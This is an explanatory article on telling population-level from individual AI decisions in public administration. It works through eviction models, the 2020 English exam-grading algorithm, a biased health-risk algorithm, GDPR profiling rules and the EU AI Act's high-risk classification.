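# Population-level and individual decisions in AI risk classification

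## What population-level and individual decisions are

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make both individual and population-level decisions. An *individual decision* is about one identified or identifiable person, as when a welfare office relies on a score to grant or refuse an applicant's benefit. A *population-level decision*, also called an aggregate decision, divides resources such as money, staff or attention among places, groups or periods, or sets measures for them, without choosing among named persons. For example, a health ministry might rely on a forecast to share out vaccine among districts. Many rules on AI, including parts of the European Union's AI Act, treat systems that inform individual decisions more strictly than systems that inform population-level ones. The same software can inform both kinds of decision, which makes it harder to say which rules it should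 meet.

### One model, three uses

In a hypothetical city, the housing department uses a model to help prevent evictions. The model gives every renting household a score, the estimated probability that its landlord will go to court to evict it within the next year. The budget office adds up the scores in each ward and divides the year's prevention fund among the wards in proportion to the totals. The outreach team ranks streets by their average score and sends caseworkers to every home on the highest-ranked streets. A rent-assistance unit identifies the hundred households with the highest scores, by name and address, and offers them money first.

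The *unit of output* is the person, household, street, district, school or cohort that the score or forecast describes. In this city it is always the household. The *unit of decision* is what the people using the output choose between, and it varies by office. Only the rent-assistance office makes individual decisions, since a name and address identify the tenants.

| Use of the model | Unit of output | Unit of decision | Who feels the effect |
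|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the prevention fund | Household | Ward | Every tenant who needs the fund, whatever their own score |
| Planning outreach visits | Household | Street | Tenants who get a caseworker at the door, and tenants on the streets left out |
| Flagging households for help | Household | Household | The hundred flagged households, and those just below the cut-off |

The last column matters because people can lose out from a decision that never mentions them. The scores in a ward add up to the number of court filings the model predicts there. Suppose it predicts 100 in the north ward and 40 in the south, and the fund holds €1.4 million. The north gets €1 million and the south €400,000, which is €10,000 per predicted filing in both. But if another 40 households in the south lose their homes each year to landlords who never go to court, and the north has no such cases, a split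 based on actual need would be 100 to 80. The south would then get about €622,000. It loses about €222,000 without any official turning down a tenant.

The figures are invented, but real eviction data has the same weakness. *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues, 2024) points out that court records, where they exist at all, cover only a fraction of the places where evictions may occur.

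American researchers have built models at each of these scales. Mashiat and colleagues describe a Dallas study that predicted eviction rates for census tracts, which are statistical areas averaging about 4,000 residents. It produced no scores for individual households. Someone worried about misuse would see that as a safeguard, but Mashiat and colleagues regard it as a drawback because tract-level figures give little help in finding the households that need assistance.

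Their own model works at a finer scale, scoring individual multi-unit residential properties in St. Louis City and County, Missouri, by the likelihood of an eviction filing. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a property with a filing above one without, where guessing would score 0.5. With past evictions alone, the model reached 0.76. Facts about the neighbourhood, such as income, rents and racial make-up, raised that to 0.84, and facts about the owner raised it to 0.89. So a score for one building can depend a good deal on data about the surrounding area.

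Mashiat and colleagues then simulated caseworkers who followed the scores from property to property. In the same amount of time, these simulated caseworkers reached 8.5% more eviction-prone properties than those who chose by neighbourhood, a fairly modest gain, and 28% more than those who went to buildings with recent evictions.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offers a close parallel to the flagging of named persons. The county gave out rental assistance largely first-come, first-served to tenants who asked for it. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, worked with its human services department on an alternative. Their model covers tenants who have an active eviction filing from the past four months and are not already homeless. It uses about 7,000 variables for each tenant, including visits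 to mental and physical health services, and selects the 100 people most likely to need homelessness services within a year, which is about as many as the county can help each month.

In tests on historical data, about 20 of every 100 people the model picked went on to use those services. Picking at random would have found 2, and a simple rule that put the most recently homeless first would have found 15. Part of the case for identifying individuals is that the old process missed people who later became homeless. In each group the researchers studied, about 75 people became homeless within a year, and on average 50 of them had never applied for help. The model found 28% of those who had never applied.

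To find them, the county has to run sensitive records on every tenant facing eviction through the model, a loss of privacy that Vajiac and colleagues acknowledge. It also has to accept that about 80 of the 100 will not use homelessness services within the year. When the county uses the list to give out rent money, a wrong pick costs it money and moves someone else down the queue. If an agency used a similarly accurate list to decide which tenants to investigate, most of those it investigated would be the wrong people.

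### What a higher risk tier costs

A *risk tier* is a class in a regulatory scheme that sets heavier duties for systems that could do more harm. The AI Act treats risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, according to *Risk levels* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The European Commission describes four levels. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. It permits *high-risk systems* but subjects them to its main requirements; its Annex III lists most of the stand-alone cases. Systems such as chatbots carry disclosure duties, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The Act adds no rules for other systems, which make up most of the AI now in use in the EU.

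The high-risk tier is therefore a large step up from the bottom tier. If the city's model were high-risk, the Act would divide the duties between the *provider*, who develops the system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, who uses it. A city that builds its own model is both.

The provider must draw up technical documentation that shows how the system meets the requirements and lets authorities check this. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, allows small and medium-sized companies to use a simplified form of this documentation. Under Article 26 of the Act, the deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so far as it controls them.

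Testing must take place before the system goes on the market or into service, and Article 9 requires the provider to set the measures of success in advance. For the eviction model, the city might have to decide before testing how many of the hundred flagged households should turn out to be at real risk. It could not pick whichever measure made the model look best after running it.

Human oversight takes staff time, and the deployer must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider must deliver a system that those people can understand and monitor. *Article 14* also requires that they be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A caseworker with two minutes per household and no power to change the list would be unlikely to meet these requirements.

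Under Article 49, the provider must register itself and the system in an EU database, and a public authority that wants to use the system must also register that use. If the authority finds that the provider has not registered the system, the authority must not use it. Police, migration and border systems go into a section of the database closed to the public, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

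Public bodies must generally also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Recital 96 of the Act mentions housing and social services as examples of the public tasks concerned. This is one form of *impact assessment*, a structured review of a system's likely effects by the organisation building or using it, usually carried out before use.

These duties apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless a significant redesign makes the duties apply sooner.

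Some of the duties suit individual decisions better than aggregate ones. Deployers of Annex III systems must inform people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. The rent-assistance unit could notify each household by letter. The budget office makes its decision about wards, so it is less clear whom it would notify. Testing and documentation don't raise this problem, because a ward total can be wrong and the city can check it.

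### The older line in data-protection law

European law distinguished between statistics about groups and decisions about individuals well before it regulated AI. The distinction appears mainly in three passages of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR.

Article 4(4) defines *profiling* as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of a natural person, such as economic situation, health or behaviour. The definition applies to the processing itself, regardless of how the result is used. If the city computes household scores from individual tenants' records, it is very likely profiling those tenants, even if the budget office sees only ward totals. A model trained and run on tract-level figures, as in Dallas, is much less likely to fall under the definition. The AI Act uses this definition to limit one of its exemptions.

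Article 22 generally protects people from solely automated decisions, including those that rely on profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or authorised by national law. On its ordinary reading, the rule does not cover the division of the fund among wards, because that is not a decision about any one tenant. If software chose the hundred households and sent out the offers and refusals by itself, Article 22 would probably apply, since a refusal can lead to a family losing its home. If a caseworker examines each case and can depart from the score, the decision is not solely automated. That is much harder to argue if the caseworker approves the whole list without reading it.

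The GDPR comes closest to distinguishing between aggregate and individual decisions in recital 162, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Regulation. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties on their own. Recital 162 concerns processing for statistical purposes, which the GDPR treats with some leniency. *Guidance on the Safeguards of Statistical Processing* (2018), from the UK Statistics Authority (UKSA), notes that Article 89 allows exemptions from certain rights of the people whose data a statistician uses. In return, under recital 162, the result should be aggregate data, and neither the result nor the personal data behind it should be used "in support of measures or decisions regarding any particular natural person".

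An office that publishes only ward totals can still fail the second condition later if a colleague goes back to the household scores to draw up a list. It can also fail without using the household scores. A street's average is a *group indicator*, a statistic about a group that someone may later apply to its members. If a caseworker turns down a tenant because the street has a low average, a statistical result has supported a decision about a particular person. The leniency therefore depends on how people later use the figures, and the form in which they first appear cannot guarantee it.

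The GDPR may change. As of July 2026, a separate proposal to amend it still had to go through the EU's legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Should a system that never names a person face lighter oversight?

Suppose the city gives up its list of households. The budget office keeps its ward totals, the outreach team keeps its list of streets, and nobody outside the statistics unit can see a household's score. Tenants no longer face a decision that singles them out, so the city has no specific person to notify or hear on appeal. It would seem reasonable to exempt the city from some of the duties described above, but the question is which ones and on what conditions.

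The south ward's missing €222,000 is one reason for caution. No tenant there has a refusal letter to contest, and few could find out about the shortfall. An *audit* is an examination of a system's workings and effects against stated criteria, usually by someone other than its operator. It might reveal the shortfall by comparing the model's totals with evictions that never reached court, but the AI Act doesn't require a city whose system is in the lowest tier to commission one.

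The other reason is *function creep*, the gradual use of a system or its data for purposes other than the approved ones. The statistics unit still has the household scores, and someone in the rent-assistance unit may ask for them next winter when the fund is running low.

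## How to tell which kind of decision a system makes

A system's name is a poor guide to its use. An agency may call a tool a ward forecast and then use it to settle which tenants get a visit. A company may sell a tool for "population health" that ranks patients one by one. It is more reliable to follow the data from the input to the point where somebody acts on the result, asking five questions in order:

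1. What data go in?
2. What does the output describe?
3. What does the user choose between?
4. Does the user then treat the members of a group alike, or sort them?
5. How small are the groups?

The list of input variables shows whether a system uses data about individuals. If the list includes individual tenants' records, the system is probably profiling them, but it isn't necessarily making decisions about them. A city budget office, for example, might use household scores only to divide money among wards. Conversely, an insurer that sets each customer's premium by the burglary rate in their postcode makes a decision about every customer, even though the only personal information it needs is an address.

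To answer the second question, a reviewer can open an output file and check what each row represents. A dashboard can obscure this if its map colours whole wards but staff can click through to a table of households. The unit of output is then the household.

Documentation often leaves out the unit of decision, so it helps to ask staff what they would do differently if a number went up. If they would move a caseworker from one ward to another, they are choosing between wards, whereas if they would move a tenant up a queue, they are choosing between tenants. Their answer usually shows which kind of decision the system makes, but the answers to the last two questions can change that conclusion.

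Suppose a school board forecasts the share of pupils in each school who will fall behind in reading, and pays for an extra teacher where that share is highest. If the teacher takes the whole year group, nobody has made a decision about any individual pupil. If the forecast instead sets the number of places in a reading class, and the head teacher fills them with the pupils with the lowest test scores, the forecast and the scores together determine which children get help.

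Treating everyone alike keeps a decision at population level only if the measure applies to the group as a whole. Delivering a leaflet to every home on a street meets that condition, but adding a warning flag to every household's file does not, because a caseworker who later opens one of those files will use the flag to decide about that household.

### Reading a group's rate as a member's risk

A caseworker who relies on such a flag risks committing the *ecological fallacy*, inferring something about an individual from a statistic about their group. Suppose two wards have 1,000 households each, with 200 at risk of eviction in ward A and 100 in ward B. If the city splits its prevention fund two to one, the money matches the need.

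If an official flags every household in ward A as at risk, the flag is wrong for 800 of ward A's 1,000 households. It also misses the 100 at-risk households in ward B, a third of the 300 in the two wards.

A household's ward is somewhat informative, since flagging ward A catches 200 of the 300 at-risk households, while flagging 1,000 households at random across both wards would catch about 150. But knowing the ward helps little in predicting whether a particular household is at risk. If someone picks one household at random from each ward, there is a 74% chance that both are at risk or neither is, and an 8% chance that only the household in ward B is at risk, even though ward A has the higher rate.

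As with the wrong picks on Allegheny County's list, the 800 errors matter far more if the flag leads to an inspection than if it leads to a leaflet about legal aid.

The sociologist Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), showed how much group and individual correlations can differ. He used the 1930 United States census to compare race with illiteracy among people aged ten and over. The correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was 0.946 across nine large regions and 0.773 across the 48 states (1 is a perfect correlation). Across individuals, the correlation between race and illiteracy was only 0.203. About 16% of Black people were illiterate, against 3% of white people, so a clerk who assumed that a Black applicant could not read would have been wrong about five times in six.

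A relationship can even reverse between individuals and groups. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3% of the native-born, which gives a small positive correlation of 0.118 across individuals. Yet regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.619. This can happen when immigrants settle mainly in regions where most of the native-born can read.

Robinson traced the problem to group totals, which don't show how many people belong to both groups. New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents in the relevant age range. Based on those totals alone, the number of Black illiterate residents could be anywhere from zero to 76,000. Finding the actual number, about 4,000, required data on individuals.

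His figures also show why a test at ward level can't establish that a system works for households. The correlation rose as the areas grew, because averaging over a larger area hides more of the differences between the people in it. A developer could therefore report a close match between predicted and actual ward totals for a system that is poor at picking out households.

Some researchers think others have taken Robinson's warning too far. According to Harvard Medical School, a team at the Harvard School of Public Health that reanalysed the data did not dispute his calculations, but objected to an overemphasis on individual-level data. That objection fits the two wards, where the rates of 20% and 10% are sound evidence for dividing a fund but mislead when an official applies them to a single household.

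### How an area score becomes a personal one

As an area shrinks, its rate can become a better guide to the people in it. Suppose that risk in ward A clusters on one street, and within that street in one postcode:

| Area within ward A | Households | At risk | Wrong flags if the official flags them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ward | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| One street | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| One postcode | 15 | 12 | 3 |
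| One address | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row of the table, the area is a single household, so the area's rate is that household's status. An agency could still call this a place-based score, but it would be scoring a family. A forecast for one address will usually be a probability, such as 30%, and that is also a score for whoever lives there. Leaving out their name makes little difference if a caseworker can visit the address.

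The postcode, with only 15 households, is already close to this point. An official who knows that 12 of them are at risk knows a good deal about each one, and can easily visit all 15. The St. Louis model that Mashiat and colleagues built raises the same issue because it scores multi-unit buildings. A high score for a building with two flats narrows down which tenants are in trouble far more than a high score for a block of 60.

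A minimum group size helps protect individuals, but not completely. If all 50 households on a street were at risk, publishing the street's rate would reveal every household's status. So a reviewer should check how uniform the groups are as well as how large.

Rates for small groups are also unreliable. One extra eviction raises the yearly rate by 0.1 percentage points in a ward of 1,000 households, but by almost 7 points in a postcode of 15. A score for a smaller area is therefore closer to an individual score but is based on less evidence.

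### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of COVID-19. Ofqual, the regulator of qualifications, asked teachers to give each pupil the grade they would most likely have achieved in each subject, and to rank the pupils in order. The teachers' grades were generous. At A level, the exams pupils usually take at 18, they would have raised the share of A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Ofqual therefore had the exam boards apply a statistical model to make the grades consistent across schools and with earlier years.

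The model began with a school's past results in a subject and adjusted them for the strength of the current pupils. For each grade, it predicted the share of pupils who should get that grade or better:

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

In this formula, *c* is the share who reached the grade at that school in earlier years. *q* is the share that national patterns would predict from the earlier exam results of this year's pupils, and *p* is the same prediction for their predecessors. The factor *r* shrinks the adjustment when some pupils have no earlier results on record.

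Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) works through the example of a school with 35 pupils in a subject. In the previous three years, 42.7% of the school's pupils in the subject earned a B or better. National patterns predicted 43.7% for the new group and 38.3% for the earlier ones, and *r* was 0.89. The predicted share was therefore 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5%.

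That comes to about 17 of the 35 pupils. The model then used the teachers' ranking to assign grades in the predicted shares. The top three pupils got an A*, the next five an A, and those ranked 9th to 17th a B. The 18th pupil got a C, and the last got a U (ungraded). For a group of this size, the model did not use the grades the teachers had proposed, so it would have produced the same spread of grades even if they had proposed a B for everyone.

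These grades were provisional. The model then spaced the pupils along an artificial mark scale, and the exam boards set national grade cut-offs on that scale so that each subject's overall results matched a national prediction. This step could raise or lower the grades of pupils near a boundary.

Ofqual changed the method for small classes because it judged that no statistical model could reliably predict the grades of very small groups. It measured size with the harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the smaller of two numbers, of this year's entry and the school's past entries. If the mean was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model alone set the spread of grades. In between, Ofqual blended the two methods on a sliding scale. A class of 4 at a school with 12 past entrants had a harmonic mean of 6, so the teachers' grades carried 90% of the weight.

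Teachers tended to propose generous grades, and this favoured pupils in small classes. The share of Latin grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction, compared with 0.4 points in mathematics. Ofqual linked the largest gaps to subjects in which many schools had few entrants. Two pupils with the same proposed grade could therefore get different results because of class size.

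In a privacy impact statement, Ofqual (2020) said the model used no artificial intelligence and wrote, "Whilst we do not profile individual candidates, we do profile the centre" (a centre is usually a school or college). This fairly describes the first half of the method, which used pupils' earlier results to predict the spread of grades for the whole group. A pupil's own earlier results did not determine that pupil's grade. But the same statement explains that the model then allocates grades to students. It did this by sorting the members of each group, and the output that mattered was one grade for one pupil. On the five questions, this was an individual decision.

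A legal challenge backed by the campaign group Foxglove made a similar point at the time, arguing that the algorithm broke the GDPR by profiling individuals, according to IT Pro's *UK gov's "unfair" A-Level algorithm faces several legal challenges*. Ofqual argued that people took part, since teachers supplied the rankings and exam board officers signed off the results. In a statement carried by Computer Weekly, the UK's data-protection regulator repeated Ofqual's position and told anyone with concerns to go to the exam boards first. Human involvement affects whether a decision is solely automated, but not whether it is about a person.

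Teachers proposed 718,276 A-level grades. The process lowered 35.6% of them by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. Schools Week (2020) put the total at 39.1%, or about 281,000 grades. The process raised only about 2%. The decision to award the teachers' grades instead came on 17 August, according to the government's guidance page *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020). Each pupil finally received the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

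The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that all four countries of the United Kingdom, not just England, had combined teachers' predictions and rankings with earlier results in broadly similar ways.

### A "population health" tool that scored patients

In American healthcare, "population health management" means efforts to improve the health of a large group of patients while controlling the cost of their care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that hospitals and insurers used for this purpose. The algorithm scored patients individually, although the term "population health management" suggests decisions about districts or clinics. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people in the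 United States each year.

The researchers used data from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctor to consider enrolling them. Each score and each enrolment decision concerned a single patient, so this too was an individual decision.

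The programme was meant for people with complex health needs. Need is hard to measure, so the developer used the patient's total medical costs in the following year as a *proxy*, or measurable stand-in. The algorithm predicted those costs from insurance claims and did not use race.

It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But cost understated how ill Black patients were. They generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to obstacles such as transport and work commitments, and to mistrust and bias between patients and doctors. Because the score was based on predicted cost, Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions,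 against 3.8 for white patients with the same score.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not expect the same result from a new model, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict. When the researchers trained their own models, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted active chronic conditions.

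The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Replacing the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers were still working on the fix in 2019, so these figures come from an older version of the tool and are weak evidence about products on sale today.

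The flaw in the proxy would also have affected a population-level decision. If a hospital group had added up the same scores by clinic and used the totals to allocate nurses, clinics with many Black patients would still have received too few nurses for the illness they were treating.

### Decision table and common errors

The table gives the class for the most common combinations of output and use. The legal tier is a separate step.

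| What the output describes | What the user does with it | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Area or group | Divides money or staff among areas or groups | Population-level |
| Area or group | Gives the whole group the same service | Population-level |
| Area or group | Applies the group's rate to one member, for example to refuse help | Individual |
| Area or group | Combines it with a ranking of the members, as in the 2020 exam grading | Individual |
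| Person or household | Adds up the scores to divide a budget | Population-level, though probably with profiling |
| Person or household | Picks people for help or checks, as in the hospital programme | Individual |
| Single address or a handful of homes | Sends someone to the door | Individual in effect |

The easiest mistake is to stop too early. A reviewer who stopped halfway through the exam model would have found a grade distribution for a school and could have classified the system as population-level. The reviewer has to follow the process to the point where a person does or does not receive something.

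A system that only offers help can still make decisions about individuals. The hospital programme penalised no one, but a patient who fell just short of the cut-off could miss out on a nurse because of a score.

Reviewers may also give too much weight to human involvement. Doctors had a say in who joined the hospital programme, but their judgement changed its racial make-up very little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that would have resulted from choosing at random among patients with similar scores. The doctors' involvement also didn't change the kind of decision being made, which was still a choice among named patients.

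Caution can lead to the opposite mistake, which is to class every use of a system as individual because its inputs include personal records.

Finally, the city's eviction model needs a separate entry for each office that uses it, and a new one whenever an office starts using the scores for something else. A reviewer may miss the differences between these uses by classifying the software only once.

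## Classifying a system under the EU AI Act

The AI Act does not ask whether a decision is individual or population-level. It classifies a system mainly by its *intended purpose*, the use for which the provider says it is meant. As a result, some systems that never single anyone out are high-risk, and some that score named people are not. A provider can work out the class by asking five questions in order:

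1. Is it an AI system?
2. Does the Act prohibit the use?
3. Does the intended purpose match a use listed in Annex III?
4. If it does, does the system qualify for the *filter*, the Article 6(3) exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk?
5. Does the system profile natural persons? If so, the filter is unavailable.

Article 6(1) separately classifies certain regulated products, such as some medical devices, and their safety components as high-risk. Few systems that allocate money or staff are products of that kind.

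The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May, gives the most detailed guidance on these questions. The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities are still likely to follow the Commission's approach, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*.

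### AI systems and banned uses

Under Article 3(1), an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. Suppose the city's budget office dropped its eviction model and paid each ward €10,000 for every eviction case filed in court the previous year. A spreadsheet could calculate the payments, so the AI Act would probably not apply, even though the south ward would still get nothing for evictions that never reach court.

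Software that makes individual decisions can also fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system. Ofqual said its 2020 exam model used no AI, and a calculation might well not meet the definition if people fixed every step in advance.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, the newest of which became illegal on 2 December 2026. The ban on predicting crime covers only risk assessments of a natural person, so crime maps fall under other rules. The ban on social scoring, in Article 5(1)(c), is broader and covers groups as well as individuals. A city might break it without scoring any individual resident if it rated housing estates on their residents' behaviour over several years and then withheld unrelated services from the estates with low scores.

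### Matching a use in Annex III

Annex III lists particular high-risk uses within eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive, so a system for public services that matches none of the entries is not high-risk under the Annex, however much harm it could do. Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses, and the Act requires a yearly review of the list.

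A reviewer finds the intended purpose by reading the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider must make its own assessment before releasing the system, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

This could let providers avoid the high-risk tier by describing a system vaguely, which the European Commission tries to prevent. If a provider presents a system as broadly usable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission's draft counts those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Disclaiming a use in the terms of service does not exclude it if the provider's sales examples promote it.

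The city in the eviction example builds its own model, so its own documents determine the purpose. If they describe a tool for "directing eviction-prevention resources", the phrase covers households as well as wards and streets, so the household list would probably count as an intended use under the draft. A city that wants only the ward totals to count should say so in every document, and its claim would be more convincing if staff could not extract household scores.

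### Why so many entries mention natural persons

Many of the uses in Annex III involve evaluating or choosing "natural persons", the legal term for human beings. Others carry no such condition:

| Entry in Annex III | What it covers | Limited to natural persons? |
|---|---|---|
| Point 2 | Safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity | No |
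| Point 3(a) | Admitting people to schools and training, or assigning them to places | Yes |
| Point 4(a) | Recruiting and selecting workers | Yes |
| Point 5(a) | Eligibility for essential public benefits and services | Yes |
| Point 5(c) | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Yes |
| Point 5(d), emergency calls | Evaluating and classifying calls | Yes, calls by natural persons |
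| Point 5(d), dispatch | Sending police, fire crews or medical aid, or setting their priorities | No |

The European Commission's draft explains "natural persons" by contrast with *legal persons*, such as companies. A system that rates companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets is outside the credit-scoring entry. A system that rates people is inside it, even if it also rates companies or has other purposes. The draft's explanation does not address the distinction between individuals and groups. The limit to natural persons excludes a forecast for a ward more or less as a side effect, since a ward is not a natural person either.

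Another, better reason for the limit is that when an office wrongly refuses a benefit, one person bears the whole loss, and that person's rights to equal treatment and social protection are at stake. According to Recital 58 of the Act, people who apply for or receive public benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority. An entry about eligibility naturally describes decisions about people, because only people can be eligible. A ward gets a share of a budget, but no law entitles it to a particular amount, whereas a disabled tenant may be entitled to an allowance.

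The entries without the limit mostly concern immediate physical danger. If the software that controls a city's water supply fails, it can hurt thousands of people without evaluating any of them. So the Act does treat population-level harms as high-risk where lives are at risk, but generally not where the harm is a smaller budget or fewer staff.

The draft has trouble with borderline cases. It says that sole traders count as natural persons in their commercial activity, but concludes that a credit score for the owner of a business that is not a legal entity does not evaluate a natural person if the system uses only business data. That is hard to accept, because such an owner is usually personally liable for the business's debts. If the type of data settled the matter, a lender could score its customers by postcode and argue that it had evaluated only postcodes. Elsewhere the European Commission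 says that these entries cover systems that evaluate people "directly or indirectly", which supports the opposite conclusion and seems the sounder reading.

### Home care, insurance and emergency services

Point 5 of Annex III, on essential services, is a good test of the distinction between population-level and individual decisions, because systems that look alike can fall on different sides of it.

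Suppose a municipality has 1,000 hours of home care a week for 100 people it has already found eligible, and it uses a model to propose how many hours each person should get. These are decisions about individuals, not a population-level decision, even though the hours come from a fixed pool. Point 5(a) covers granting and reducing essential benefits and services as well as assessing eligibility. Cutting a person's care from 12 hours to 8 reduces a service, so this system is high-risk.

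A second model searches health records for people who may need preventive care, such as older residents at risk of a fall. It also picks out named individuals. But merely identifying them does not settle whether they are eligible for anything or change what they receive, so on the wording of point 5(a) the model is outside. (It could still be high-risk if it counted as a medical device.)

Both models score individuals, but they differ in whether the output settles what a person gets. That is a sensible reason to classify them differently as long as a resident whom the model misses can get the same care by asking a doctor, but not when the model is the only way to get that care. The hospital in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, used its scores to ration places in a programme. Likewise, if the municipality has 50 preventive visits to offer and 500 names on the list, and staff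 go down the list in order of score, they are in effect using the model to grant a service.

In insurance, the difference is between pricing and design. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons, but only for life and health insurance. For example, a health insurer's model might predict €1.2 million in claims next year from a group of 1,000 smokers in their fifties, and the insurer might charge each of them €1,200 plus its costs. The model is high-risk because its forecast, though it describes the group, determines the price each member pays. Most insurance pricing deliberately applies a group's rate to its members, so an entry that left out group pricing would cover very little.

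The same insurer uses another model when designing a new policy, to forecast how many customers would want physiotherapy cover. This model does not assess any individual's risk or set their premium, so point 5(c) does not apply to it.

The reason for including pricing is sound, since a customer in the wrong group pays the wrong amount. The reason for leaving out design is weaker, because a customer with depression could lose far more if the insurer drops psychiatric treatment than from a pricing error. Being able to pick another policy, the usual answer to this concern, helps only where another insurer offers the cover at a price the customer can pay. A provider also can't avoid point 5(c) by calling a tool a design aid if the tool produces a table of premiums by age and health.

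Annex III's insurance entry covers only life and health insurance, and no other entry covers an insurer that sets home insurance premiums by a postcode's burglary rate.

Emergency dispatch provides the clearest example of a high-risk system that makes population-level decisions. Suppose a fire service has six crews and three wildfires, and a model recommends where to send each crew. The service is choosing between places, and the model has no data about the people who live there. The model is still high-risk, because point 5(d) covers systems used to dispatch emergency services or to set priorities among them, whether or not they evaluate a natural person.

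A map of the regions most likely to flood over the next 20 years also describes places, but it isn't used to dispatch anyone, so it falls outside the entry. The two differ in how close their output is to an emergency response. A dispatcher has minutes to act on a recommendation, and if it is wrong, people may die before anyone can check it, whereas engineers and residents can examine a flood map for months.

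There is good reason to put dispatch in the stricter tier, but that doesn't mean the flood map is safe. If a government uses a faulty map to decide where to build flood defences, the error could leave a district exposed for decades. If the map updates every hour and a control room uses it to send rescue boats, the map has become part of dispatch and the provider would have to classify it again.

The two systems in each pair make the same kind of decision, individual or population-level. Both home-care models single people out, and neither the fire model nor the flood map does. Their classification under Annex III depends instead on whether the output determines a benefit, a price or an emergency response.

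### The filter

A provider whose system matches an Annex III use can still keep it out of the high-risk tier if it meets any one of four conditions. The provider does not have to prove separately that the risk is low. Because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights, the European Commission reads the conditions narrowly, and in light of whether the system materially influences the outcome of a decision. Its examples include these:

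| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the level applied for; spotting incomplete forms | Labelling documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished piece of work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones, for an official to review | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
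| Preparatory task | Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits case | Recommending an outcome in that case |

The condition on patterns leaves the most room for software to affect a result. A system may find that an official refused an application that colleagues would usually have granted, and the official may then change the decision. But the official must complete the assessment before the system checks it, and must reconsider the evidence in the case along with the system's finding. The system may not work out criteria from past decisions and use them to propose a new result.

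The condition on preparatory tasks matters most for group statistics. Suppose a caseworker handling an application for rent assistance sees a page showing the eviction rate in the applicant's ward. The draft allows a system to supply general information that supports a decision, so the page might qualify as preparatory. If the software instead used the ward's rate to mark this applicant "low priority", it would be evaluating the case and could not qualify. Splitting the work among several programs would not make it qualify either, because the draft requires linked systems to be assessed together.

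### Why a human reviewer does not change the class

Having a caseworker approve every name on a city's household list does not lower the system's risk class under the AI Act, though it could matter under Article 22 of the GDPR. The class depends on the system's purpose, and the European Commission reasons that a human reviewer does not change that purpose. The Act also requires human oversight of every high-risk system. If oversight were enough to lower the class, every system that met this requirement would stop being high-risk.

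Human involvement can still be evidence of whether the filter applies, because it shows how much of the work the software does. If a caseworker assesses each application from the beginning and the software only turns scanned payslips into text, the provider has a good case that the task is procedural. The provider has no such case if the software ranks the applicants and the caseworker confirms the ranking, even if the caseworker is very experienced.

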